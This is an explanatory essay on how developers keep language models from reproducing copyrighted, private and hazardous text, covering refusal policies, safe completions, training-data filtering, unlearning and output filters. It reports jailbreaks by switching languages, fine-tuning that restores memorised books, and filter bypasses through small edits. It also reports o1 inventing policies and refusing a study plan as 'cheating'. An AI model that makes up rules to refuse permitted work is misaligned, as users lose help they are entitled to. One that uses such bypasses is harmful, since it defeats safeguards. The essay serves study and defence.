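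The Fable 5.1 prompt has a similar rule for harmful substances and weapons. Claude must decline to give technical details that would enable someone to build a weapon, however the user frames the request, and must not "rationalize compliance by citing public availability or assuming legitimate research intent".

Refusing to repeat a single well-known fact often inconveniences students without stopping anyone dangerous. This is less true of a whole procedure, even one found in every university library, because a model can save someone the work of finding the right document among many wrong ones, translating it and asking what an unclear step means. The model also can't verify that a text is as easy to find as the user claims, and it may have memorised the text from a page that has since been taken down.

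Refusing harms some legitimate users, and Anthropic deals with part of this problem outside the conversation by offering the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.1 has extra safety measures for capabilities with both good and harmful uses, while Mythos 5.1 lacks those measures and is available only to approved organisations. A company can check a laboratory's identity before granting access, which a chatbot can't do during a conversation.

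Claude declines to explain how to make illegal drugs or how much of them to take, but it should give safety information that could save a life, such as dangerous interactions and signs of an overdose. If a user asks for a hazardous document that also covers first aid, the model can give accurate first aid advice without reproducing the rest.

OpenAI and Anthropic may differ on text the user supplies. OpenAI lets its models transform such text even when it contains restricted material, while Anthropic's weapons rule doesn't mention such an exception. OpenAI's argument that the user already has the text is convincing for a content moderator sorting drug advertisements. It is weaker for a weapons manual in a language the user can't read, because translating the manual makes it usable.

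### Safe completions

For years OpenAI trained its models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This approach works badly when the intent is unclear. A detailed question about a pathogen could come from a student or an attacker, and both a full answer and a refusal would be wrong for one of them.

OpenAI's researchers described an alternative in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) and used it to train GPT-5. The training judges the safety of the answer instead of guessing at the user's motives. Each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the model learns from their product:

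reward = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general explanation without usable steps has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general explanation. Explaining a refusal well or suggesting a safe alternative can also count as helpful, so training can favour these over a bare refusal even when the model can't give any of the information requested.

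OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and also ran a controlled experiment in which only the safety training differed. In both comparisons, safe completions made the models safer and more helpful, most clearly on requests with both harmful and legitimate uses. Their unsafe answers also tended to be less severe. OpenAI measured safety against its own policies, so the results show that the models followed those policies better, but not whether the policies allow and prohibit the right things.

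The method depends on recognising where a general explanation becomes usable, which can be awkward. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb. The model declines, then offers to describe the general engineering process for remotely activating a harmless device. A curious reader would learn nothing about the subject from this, and a cautious one would prefer the model to change direction entirely. It would be better to explain how bomb disposal teams work, or the law on explosives.

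Partial answers can also add up over a long conversation, just as short quotations from a song can. A model that judges each reply separately may provide an overview, then a clarification, then a comparison of two methods, until the user has most of a procedure. To avoid this, the model needs to judge its replies as a whole.

Safe completions help less with private text, because the general statement is usually the harmful part. For example, "He had treatment for an addiction" discloses the secret even though it gives no dates or dosages.

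### Taking hazardous documents out of the training data

A model can't recite a document that it wasn't trained on. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and others. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then a classifier, a small model trained to sort text, to choose which to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

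The filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected only by existing post-training methods. This resistance matters most for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can train them further and remove a learned refusal.

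Anthropic reported a similar experiment the same month. Filtering out documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced a model's advantage over random guessing on harmful questions by about a third, with little effect on harmless tasks.

*Deep Ignorance* also found that the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it into the conversation. A chatbot with a search tool can fetch a document that its developer removed from training, so it still needs a rule for handling fetched text. The study covered only biological threats, used fairly small models, and measured knowledge with test questions instead of real attempts to cause harm. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science.

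Personal data is harder to filter. Documents about biological weapons share a vocabulary that software can search for, but names and addresses occur in almost every kind of text, most of it harmless. Removing every mention of people would also leave a model unable to answer questions about history and current affairs.

### Quoting extremist texts

Extremist writing often does harm by persuading people, so the model has to consider how it presents the words as well as what they say. OpenAI forbids its models from praising or aiding violent extremist agendas but allows factual and critical discussion, including short quotations.

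In one example, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites and for an explanation of why it is harmful. A good answer quotes a single line, labels it as extremist propaganda from a 1930s leaflet and explains how it dehumanises people. A bad answer quotes the same line and adds only that it was a common slogan at the time. Giving a date and source is not enough without explaining the harm.

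Critical framing doesn't justify reproducing an unlimited amount of hazardous text. In another example, a user asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to the terrorist group ISIS. OpenAI treats writing one as a violation even if the model first disclaims the pamphlet's views. The reader can cut the disclaimer and keep the pamphlet. The same applies to a request to recite a killer's whole manifesto after a sentence condemning it.

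Scholars sometimes publish such texts in full. After the copyright in Adolf Hitler's *Mein Kampf* expired in Germany, the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich published an edition with more than 3,500 notes in 2016. A model can't easily do the same, because it would have to reliably annotate a whole book as it recited it, and users could copy the original without the notes. But it can point researchers to the edition and discuss any passage they paste in.

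The law may also forbid what a company's policy allows. New Zealand banned the manifesto of the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, and made possessing or sharing it an offence. A model serving users there should discuss the document without quoting it at length, or preferably at all.

Many short quotations collected together can serve as a handbook, and Anthropic recognises this in its rules on grooming, the process by which an abuser wins a child's trust. When Claude teaches parents or teachers to recognise grooming, it may give a few illustrative phrases, but not a categorised list of word-for-word lines with notes on how each one works. The longer list would add little for a reader who wants to protect children, and an abuser could use it as a script. The same limit makes sense for recruitment messages.

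Some extremist publications mix ideology with practical instructions. A model may quote the ideology, but instructions for carrying out an attack fall under the hazard rule, and surrounding them with criticism does not make them safe to reproduce.

### Comparing the responses

The table assumes a rule that allows short quotations of copyrighted text and follows OpenAI's approach to supplied text.

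| Response | Copyrighted text | Private text | Hazardous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Right for a whole work or long extract; offer an alternative | Right for most private details; don't reveal whether the information exists or a guess is correct | Right for usable instructions, and for any help once the user states a harmful purpose |
| Summary | Usually safe if it doesn't retell the work closely | Usually discloses the secret; suitable for facts that are appropriate to share, such as an official's public role | Safe if it omits steps, quantities and other usable detail |
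| Short quotation | Allowed up to the quotation limit, with the source | A low word limit gives no protection, since an address is only a few words; public statements are fine | Allowed for passages without usable detail; extremist propaganda also needs a critical frame |
| Transformation of supplied text | Allowed; don't continue the text from memory | Allowed, as when sorting a directory the user uploaded; don't add details about the people in it | Allowed if there is no sign of harmful intent; don't complete, correct or improve instructions |

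## Training the behaviour to hold when the request is reworded

A rule covers every way of asking for a text, but a training set contains only some of them. How the model handles other requests depends mostly on the training examples. A model that has learned to decline a plain request for a song's lyrics may still recite them when the user asks in another language or for one verse at a time. It may also refuse to recite a hymn from 1890 because the request looks like one it learned to decline.

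The most common method is refusal training, in which developers train the model on typical forbidden requests paired with direct refusals. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) notes that numerous studies have found this method weak against kinds of request missing from the training data. Changing the language of a request can be enough to get round the refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, researchers fine-tuned several small models on a safer model's refusals and tested them in many languages. The fine-tuning made every small model easier to jailbreak, raising the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 percentage points. Refusals in borderline cases were a main cause, and removing them from the training data reduced or reversed the damage. The test used harmful requests, not requests for copyrighted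 text, but it shows that adding refusals to the training data doesn't always make a model more reliable.

### From a rule to a set of examples

Nobody can label examples consistently if the rule is vague. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-4 to find weak points in draft policies. The model labelled content under each draft, explained where its labels differed from those of human reviewers and suggested clearer wording. Reviewers applying a quotation limit might disagree about whether a translated verse counts, and it takes less work to settle that before writing thousands of examples.

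The developer then chooses works of each legal status the rule distinguishes, such as protected, public domain and licensed. Each group should include works that appear often in the model's training data and works that appear rarely. If all the protected works are famous hits and all the public domain works are obscure hymns, the model can get every answer right based on fame alone. Some works should fall just before the public domain cut-off and others just after it. Since the cut-off moves every January, the examples can state different cut-off years in the system prompt, so that the model learns to compare dates instead of memorising a fixed list.

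For each work, the developer writes several requests for the same text. One is plain, and the others use different wording, switch to another language, ask for the text in pieces or give a pretext. A model can draft these, but a person should check that each version still asks for the same amount of text, because the right answer may be different if it asks for less.

Every request that the model should decline also needs a close match that it should answer. The two should differ only in a fact that matters under the rule:

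| What differs | Decline, and offer an alternative | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Status | All the words of a 1995 song, in Spanish | All the words of an 1895 song, in Spanish |
| Amount | The first chapter of a 1980s novel, for a lesson | The first sentence of the same novel, for a lesson |
| Source | The next page of a novel, after the user pastes one page | A summary of the pasted page |
| Type of detail | The mayor's personal phone number | The phone number of the mayor's office |

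Unless the training data pairs requests the model should refuse with similarly worded ones it should answer, a model can do well in training by refusing whenever it sees the word "lyrics". For private text, developers can use invented people and records, which keeps real addresses out of the training set. But the model has no memorised details about an invented person to withhold, so developers need a separate test of whether it withholds real details it has memorised.

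### A small example with counts

Suppose a developer picks 60 protected works and 30 in the public domain, and writes requests in six styles. Each protected work gets two requests per style, one over the quotation limit and one within it. Each public domain work gets one request per style, for the whole text:

(60 × 6 × 2) + (30 × 6) = 900 requests

The model should decline 360 of these and answer 540. The developer keeps 12 protected works, 6 public domain works and two of the styles out of training, which divides the requests as follows:

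| Set | Protected works | Public domain works | Styles | Decline | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 48 | 24 | 4 | 192 | 288 | 480 |
| Test: new works | 12 | 6 | the same 4 | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Test: new styles | 48 | 24 | 2 others | 96 | 144 | 240 |
| Test: both new | 12 | 6 | 2 others | 24 | 36 | 60 |

If the model leaks more on new works than it did in training, it has probably learned a list of titles, and if it leaks more on new styles, it has learned particular phrasings. A random split of the 900 requests would hide both problems, because almost every work and every style would appear on both sides. The multilingual result above is a reason to hold out whole languages too.

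The last row is the closest to real use, but 24 requests are too few to be reassuring. A model that leaks on 12% of such requests would still have about a one in twenty chance of leaking on none of the 24. A real test set would need several times as many works.

### Grading against the rule

The developer can first fine-tune the model on good replies, then have it write its own replies and reward the better ones. The grader is usually another model that is given the written rule. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* cites the training of GPT-4, which used a rule-based reward of this kind to penalise replies that broke the policy.

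To judge recitation, the grader also needs the work's status and a reference copy of the text. It should score whether the reply followed the rule and whether it gave the user what the rule allows. Multiplying the two scores, as OpenAI does for safe completions, gives no reward to a reply that is helpful but leaks the text, and little to an unnecessary refusal.

The share of examples that call for a refusal matters as much as the formula. In the training set above, a model that refused everything would be right in 192 of 480 cases, or 40%. If nine in ten examples called for a refusal, the same model would be right 90% of the time, and training would do little to correct it.

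A grader that doesn't compare a recited Keats ode with the real text will reward made-up lines that sound right. A reply that gives the lines the model knows and admits the gap should score higher than one that invents two lines to fill it. When a user asks for a text in pieces, the grader has to score the whole conversation, because each reply may be within the limit even if together they exceed it.

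### Training a model to prefer a paraphrase

Refusals help only when a model recognises that someone is asking for an existing text. When Claude allegedly put lines from "American Pie" into a new song, nobody had asked for the original. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) developed Paraphrase Preference Optimization (ParaPO), a training method to reduce this kind of unintended regurgitation.

The researchers took a million web documents, gave the model the first 64 tokens of each and compared the next 32 tokens it generated with the original. They kept the 16,000 passages that it reproduced most closely. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then paraphrased each passage, and the researchers used the paraphrase as the preferred text and the original as the rejected one.

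Training used direct preference optimization, a standard method for learning from such pairs. For an original x and its paraphrase y, it minimises

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] − β log [π(x) / π₀(x)] )

π is the probability that the model assigns to a text, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the effect. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training multiplies the probability of the paraphrase by e² and that of the original by e⁻⁸. The expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 1, and the loss falls to about 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two texts' changes in log probability, so training can lower it mainly by making the original less likely.

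Chen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and on Tulu 3 8B, a version of the same model with full post-training. In the table, the web and book columns give the percentage of passages for which the model's continuation matched more than half of the original wording in order. The third column gives the percentage of 11-word runs in newly written stories, poems and speeches that also occur in a large text collection. The last column gives the percentage of public domain books and poems whose opening the model could recite when asked for the work by title, so a higher number is better there.

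| Model | Web | Books | New writing | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| + unlearning of the book passages | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| + ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| + instruction not to copy, no new training | 16.0 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| + ParaPO | 15.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| + ParaPO with a switch, copying off | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
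| + ParaPO with a switch, copying on | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

ParaPO reduced copying from books even though its training passages came from the web, so the model learned something more general than a list of passages to avoid. The training also nearly eliminated the model's ability to recite public domain works. None of the 16,000 training pairs showed a case where the original wording was right, so the model had no way to learn that such cases exist.

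In the version with a switch, each pair comes with a system prompt that reads either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No", and under "Yes" the original becomes the preferred text. The researchers also mixed in general preference data to protect the model's other abilities. With copying on, Tulu recalled quotations almost as well as before. With copying off, it reproduced far fewer web passages, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well a model follows instructions, fell from 32.8 to 23.9. Without the general data, the score fell to 5.2.

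A developer's software could check a work's status and set the switch for each request. The switch should work only in the system prompt, since users could otherwise type it themselves. The experiment used only two fixed phrases, so it doesn't show that a model would follow a full quotation rule written in ordinary sentences.

The method also needs passages that the particular model has memorised, so a developer would have to search for them again for each new model. When trained on randomly chosen passages instead, Llama still reproduced 12.6% of the book passages, compared with 1.6% after normal ParaPO. ParaPO hardly changed how many five-word runs matched existing text, and the researchers suspect that the model departs from a memorised text only after repeating a good part of it. The model could therefore easily still reproduce a song's hook. The researchers tested no model with more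 than 8 billion weights, and ParaPO doesn't address copied plots or characters.

### Teaching the model to reason over the policy

ParaPO changes which wording a model prefers, but it can't teach the difference between a song from 1895 and one from 1995. For that, the model has to apply the rule to the facts of a request. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to train this in its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer:

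1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant policy text in the system prompt, and have the model reason about a request and answer it.
3. Remove the policy from these examples, filter them with a grader that can see it, and fine-tune the model on what remains.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same grader to reward good answers.

The model has to recall the policy, because its training examples contain reasoning about the policy but their prompts no longer include it. OpenAI argued that models trained only on labelled examples have to infer the rule from them, and often misjudge where it applies. Asked for a whole song from 1995, a model trained on reasoning about the policy might reason that the song is protected, that the request exceeds the limit, and that a summary would help. The same steps apply when the request comes in another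 language.

In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) reported that the model avoided unsafe answers to 92% of difficult forbidden requests, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. It also answered slightly more of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set of questions that only look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. In tests of regurgitation, the o1 models scored at or near 100%. These tests count a refusal as correct whenever someone asks for training data, so a model that refused every request for a quotation would also score 100%. OpenAI did not report how often the models provided quotations that they should have provided.

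Recalling the policy creates a new kind of error, because the model can misremember it. OpenAI used a monitor to look for deception in about 100,000 of o1's answers. In 91 of them, the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, it refused to help with a study plan for a university application because it had decided that this would be cheating. The rate is below 0.1% across all kinds of request, but a complicated quotation rule gives a model more to get wrong.

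Good reasoning can't correct a wrong fact. Niimi found that a model hardly learned the publication years of academic papers, and a model that misdates a song will apply the copyright rule to the wrong date. The reasoning can also leak protected text, for instance if the model writes out a lyric to count its words. OpenAI notes that the reasoning summaries shown to ChatGPT users could break the company's policies, so a developer should grade the summaries along with the answer.

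Later work suggests that this training does not fully replace old habits. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used seven reasoning models as teachers to train six smaller student models. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, which stayed measurably closer to the original model's behaviour. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each request, many requests that had drawn an unsafe answer drew a safe one more than half the time, so testing each request only once would miss many leaks. Larger or more capable teachers did not reliably produce safer students, but very small teachers harmed the students' general abilities more.

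*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) compares detailed safety codes with simple ones plus illustrative cases. In one of its examples, a model trained with cases reasoned correctly about a harmful request without ever having received the detailed code. Training with cases should suit copyright, where an example of a permitted quotation often explains more than another clause. *PolicyAlign* (2026) trains a model directly from a written policy by having it learn from its own policy-guided answers. The resulting model still answered 88.8% of XSTest's harmless requests, while other training methods caused many more refusals.

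### How a refusal can spread

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds, although they had not been looking for one. A feature is a recurring pattern in a model's internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept or behaviour. Their paper, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3 8B. They trained a program to break the activity of both models into features, with some reserved for each model alone, and the copyright feature appeared only in GPT-OSS-20B.

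Strengthening the feature made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it made the model stop refusing and try to produce the text. Its output was usually invented, and much of it was incoherent.

The experiment suggests that the model's decision to refuse is partly separate from its ability to recall text, and that the refusal isn't tied to particular works. It doesn't show that the texts were absent from the model. The model may never have memorised them, or the intervention may have disrupted recall along with everything else. Jiralerspong and Bricken studied this refusal in one fairly small model and make no claim about how training produced the feature. They also found that some other kinds of feature appeared in only some of their training runs.

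The sandwich refusal came from deliberate interference, but ordinary training can also make a model apply a narrow rule more broadly than intended. ParaPO's effect on public domain quotations is the clearest case, because the researchers only wanted to reduce copying of memorised web passages. Even a plain instruction not to copy, with no new training, cut Tulu's quotation recall from 28.0% to 17.3%. Anthropic's concern that a narrow rule can teach a broader lesson therefore applies to recitation and, to a lesser extent, to system prompts.

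A model is likely to learn a broader rule than intended when that rule fits the training examples equally well. If every request for exact words ends in a refusal, "never give exact words" fits the data and is simpler than a rule about publication dates and excerpt lengths. The broader rule no longer fits if the training data also includes examples where the model reproduces the MIT License, a Shakespeare sonnet or a contract the user has pasted in. Developers have to keep such examples whenever they add new refusals, or training the model not to reproduce one song may also make it refuse to reproduce public domain poems.

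### What stays in the weights

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that further fine-tuning restored long word-for-word recall in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and the longest unbroken runs passed 460 words. In Llama 3.1 405B, the researchers could recover up to 92.0% of a book's words before post-training, between 10.5% and 24.5% after it, and between 49.7% and 80.3% after their own fine-tuning. These percentages count matches as short as five words, so they overstate how much of a book a reader would get in one piece. Even so, the long runs are strong evidence that the text had stayed in the models.

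Refusal training changes a model's output but can leave memorised text in its weights. A developer that lets customers fine-tune its model can't assume that the refusals will survive, even if the customer has no interest in copyrighted books. It should repeat the recitation tests on each fine-tuned version and keep any output filter in place. The developer can't do either for versions that people make from downloaded weights. The finding also weakens a legal defence that relies on refusals, particularly if the court treats the weights as a copy.

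### Trying to remove the text itself

Unlearning is an attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen a particular text. Ideally, the result would match a model retrained from scratch without that text, but retraining is usually too expensive. The simplest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to make the text less probable, the reverse of ordinary training. Some other methods, such as ParaPO, treat the text as a rejected answer, while others disrupt the model's internal response to it.

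Many of these methods hide a text without removing it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes methods meant to remove knowledge from those meant only to suppress it, and says that full, irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. *TULIP* (2026) makes a similar point about methods that only lower the probability of the unwanted words.

One way to tell the difference is to train the model a little more and see whether the text returns. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried this with several unlearning methods and models in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. In one test, unlearning lowered a model's accuracy on the material it was meant to forget from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. A single training pass over that material brought accuracy back to about 77%. Stronger or repeated unlearning could cause lasting loss, but it often damaged the rest of the model too.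 Xu and colleagues found only one case in which the forgetting seemed both permanent and limited to its target.

Training on the deleted material may simply teach it again, so other experiments train on different text. *BLUR* (2025) tested three unlearning methods and recovered some of the forgotten content in every case, even with text that had little to do with the subject, though related text recovered more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on sentences of a similar form brought back forgotten facts even when those sentences were about other people or things, while text on the same topic in a different form did not. A customer's harmless fine-tuning data could therefore undo a deletion by accident.

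Researchers can also look inside the model. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret that the researchers had edited out returned after one to three steps of training on it, and a probe of the model's internal activity could detect it even before then. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, developed a score for how much knowledge remains. They copy the unlearned model's internal activity into the original model, one layer at a time, and measure how much worse the original becomes at predicting the deleted fact. They then compare this drop with the drop caused by a model that never saw the fact:

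erasure at a layer = drop with the unlearned model ÷ drop with the model that never saw the fact

If the drops are 0.5 and 2.0, the layer has lost a quarter of the knowledge. The final score is an average over the layers that held the fact, weighted by how much of it each held. In a comparison of 20 measures, this one best distinguished models that had seen the data from models that had not. A common measure based on matching output text did much worse. However, the method needs a second model trained without the fact, which commercial developers rarely have.

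How a method suppresses a text may still matter in practice. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) found that preference-based methods were better at resisting attempts to extract the knowledge than methods that taught the model to refuse. Unlearning one collection does little to stop the model reproducing others. In the ParaPO experiments, unlearning removed all the book passages but left most of the web passages and had almost no effect on copying in new writing.

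A person who asks a company to delete their data may also want proof. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh's *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (2026) tested eleven deletion methods against four requirements: the model should forget the data, it should keep its other knowledge, outsiders should be unable to detect what was removed, and the company should be able to show that the deletion worked. None met all four. Only one kept enough of the model's other knowledge, and it let outsiders detect what the company had removed. Tiwary and colleagues improved the results with a system that drafts each answer with the original model and rejects drafts containing the material to be forgotten. But the original model stays in use and still contains the text, so the system is more like an output filter than deletion.

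Leaving a document out before training avoids these problems, but the developer has to know in advance which documents to exclude. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) proposes a way to postpone that decision. The model has shared neurons that are active for every document, and each source also activates its own small selection from a pool of other neurons. Details unique to one source tend to collect in that source's selection, while knowledge that many sources repeat collects in the shared neurons. To remove a source, the developer switches off its selection.

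The researchers trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, treating each as a separate source. Switching off an article removed most of the facts found only in that article and left related knowledge intact, much as retraining without the article would. In a separate test with the *Harry Potter* books, further training reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps but did not reverse this kind of removal.

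A developer has to build the design in before training, so it can't help with existing models. It may also work least well for the texts that people most often ask a model to recite. A popular lyric appears on hundreds of websites, and if each site counts as a separate source, the words could end up in the shared neurons, where they can't be switched off. To prevent this, the developer would have to find all the copies before training and label them as one source.

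## Adding checks on the output: filters and decoding methods

Refusals learned in training can fail, so companies also add software that checks or constrains the text as the model produces it. Because this software works on the output, it can catch a lyric even when the user didn't ask for one. A company can also add a song to the software's index the day a complaint arrives, without retraining the model.

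Customers may want the check too. GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, promises to cover business customers against certain legal claims. It used to do so only if they used a filter that blocks code matching public code.

Some checks examine a finished reply. Others change decoding, the step that picks each token, so that the model is less likely to write the protected text.

### Looking up runs of words in an index

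The simplest filter splits a reply into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters, and looks each one up in an index of protected text. If n is 10 words, the first n-gram covers words 1 to 10, the second covers words 2 to 11, and so on. n must be large enough that the filter doesn't block common phrases, but small enough that it catches short copied passages.

An index of every run of words in a large collection takes up a lot of memory, so developers often use a Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a run, the software applies several hash functions to it, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a run, the software computes its positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the run was definitely not added. If all of them are 1, it probably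 was, but other runs may have set the same bits by coincidence.

A Bloom filter therefore never misses an exact match, but it sometimes reports a match that doesn't exist. With N entries, m bits and h hash functions, the chance of a false match is about

f = (1 − e^(−hN/m))^h

With the best choice of h, the size needed for a given f is

m = −N × ln(f) / (ln 2)²

Suppose a company wants to index a million songs with about 300 ten-word runs each, or 300 million runs in total. It needs about 360 megabytes and seven hash functions for a false-match rate of 1%, or about 1.1 gigabytes and 20 hash functions for a rate of one in a million.

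The larger filter is worth the memory if a single match blocks the whole reply. A 500-word reply contains 491 ten-word runs, so a filter with a 1% false-match rate would produce about five false matches and block almost every reply. At a rate of one in a million, it would wrongly block about one reply in 2,000. The filter could instead act only on several matches in a row, which rarely happen by coincidence.

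The Bloom filter stores no readable text, so a company can run it without keeping the works on the same servers. Adding a work is easy, but removing one usually means rebuilding the filter, because other entries may share its bits. A company would have to rebuild it every year to remove any works that enter the public domain each January.

### Blocking a match during generation

A filter that rejects a finished reply may have to ask the model for another, and a model that has memorised a passage strongly may produce it again. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, described a method called MemFree that prevents the match during decoding:

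1. The model proposes the next token.
2. Software joins it to the previous nine tokens and looks up the run of ten in a Bloom filter.
3. If the run is in the filter, the software sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.
4. The process repeats for the next token.

They built the index from the Pile, the 800-gigabyte public dataset used to train the GPT-Neo models. To save space, they included only runs of ten tokens that occurred at least ten times, since models are most likely to memorise repeated text. This filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 gigabytes for all the runs. It could do 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

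MemFree reduced the number of training passages that the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced exactly from more than 12,000 to four. Those four weren't in the filter because each occurred fewer than ten times in the training data. The method also blocked some harmless text, such as the sentence about the quick brown fox.

Ippolito and colleagues built MemFree mainly to show that stopping exact copies is not enough. After the filter blocked a token, the model often produced a near equivalent, such as a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" for "and", and then continued the memorised passage. Because MemFree only breaks up runs of ten tokens, a passage can get through with nine of every ten tokens unchanged. The researchers found the same weakness in Copilot's filter, which let through memorised code when the model made small errors, and they could also bypass it deliberately.

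That result is from 2022, and later filters deal with some of these problems. They can ignore differences in case, punctuation and spacing, join short matches into longer ones, or rewrite a whole passage instead of a single token. A method can also compare the model's predictions with those of a model trained on different data, which avoids the need to match text.

### Finding long quotations and rewriting them

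Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, combined a Bloom filter with a second language model that rewrites copied passages. Their system, BloomScrub, works on the finished reply:

1. Software removes differences in spacing, punctuation and case, then looks up every run of 25 characters.
2. It joins consecutive matches into longer quotations. For example, 26 matches in a row make a quotation of 25 + 26 − 1 = 50 characters.
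3. If any quotation reaches a chosen threshold, the rewriting model receives the reply and a list of the quotations to reword.
4. The software checks the new version and repeats the process up to a set number of times.
5. If a long quotation remains, the system can refuse to answer.

The last step provides the guarantee because a Bloom filter never misses an exact match. No quotation that reaches the threshold can get through if it matches an indexed work exactly, apart from formatting differences that the software ignores. The guarantee doesn't cover works outside the index, close paraphrases or copied plots.

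Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on news articles so that it would recite them. They then gave it the first 200 tokens of each article and compared its continuation with the next 200. The table shows results for 28,000 *New York Times* articles when refusing was not an option. The two middle columns give the longest match between any reply and the real continuation, and the last column gives accuracy on questions about facts in the articles.

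| Method | Longest match in characters | Longest match in words | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 542 | 126 | 47.9% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 542 | 126 | 44.2% |
| MemFree | 73 | 18 | 45.0% |
| R-CAD | 291 | 57 | 47.9% |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 11 | 47.8% |

R-CAD looks up the protected passage and makes the words it contains less likely. It sometimes produced invented words or ran words together, because it changes the probabilities of single tokens. MemFree had similar problems, and its output stayed close to the protected passage in edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another. BloomScrub's output was further from the passage, probably because its second model rewrote the whole text.

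About a fifth of unprotected replies contained a quotation of more than 100 characters from somewhere in the collection. BloomScrub reduced that share to almost zero. With a stricter limit of 50 characters, 10.9% of its replies still contained a longer quotation, so it had to refuse those to meet the guarantee. Average relevance then fell from 2.9 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. The model had been trained to recite these articles, so an ordinary chatbot would probably need far fewer rewrites and refusals.

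Some of the remaining quotations were names that nobody can reword. "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" is 62 characters long, so a system that strictly enforced the 50-character limit would block it. A list of exempt names would solve this particular problem.

Rewriting also turns an accurate quotation into a false one if the second model changes words inside the quotation marks. Shortening the quotation or paraphrasing it without quotation marks is safer.

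### Limiting how far a model can depart from a safe one

A filter that looks for matching text can protect only the works in its index. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposed a mathematical test that instead compares the model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work. If the two models give similar probabilities to every output, the real model can't be much more likely to copy the work than the safe model, which could only produce it by accident.

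They called this property near access-freeness. Let p be the model, x the user's request, y a possible output and safe_C a model trained without access to the work C. In its strict form, p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C, every request x and every output y that p can produce,

log₂ [ p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x) ] ≤ k

The number k is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the permitted ratio. Adding up the probabilities of all the outputs that are substantially similar to C gives

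Pr(p copies C) ≤ 2ᵏ × Pr(safe_C copies C)

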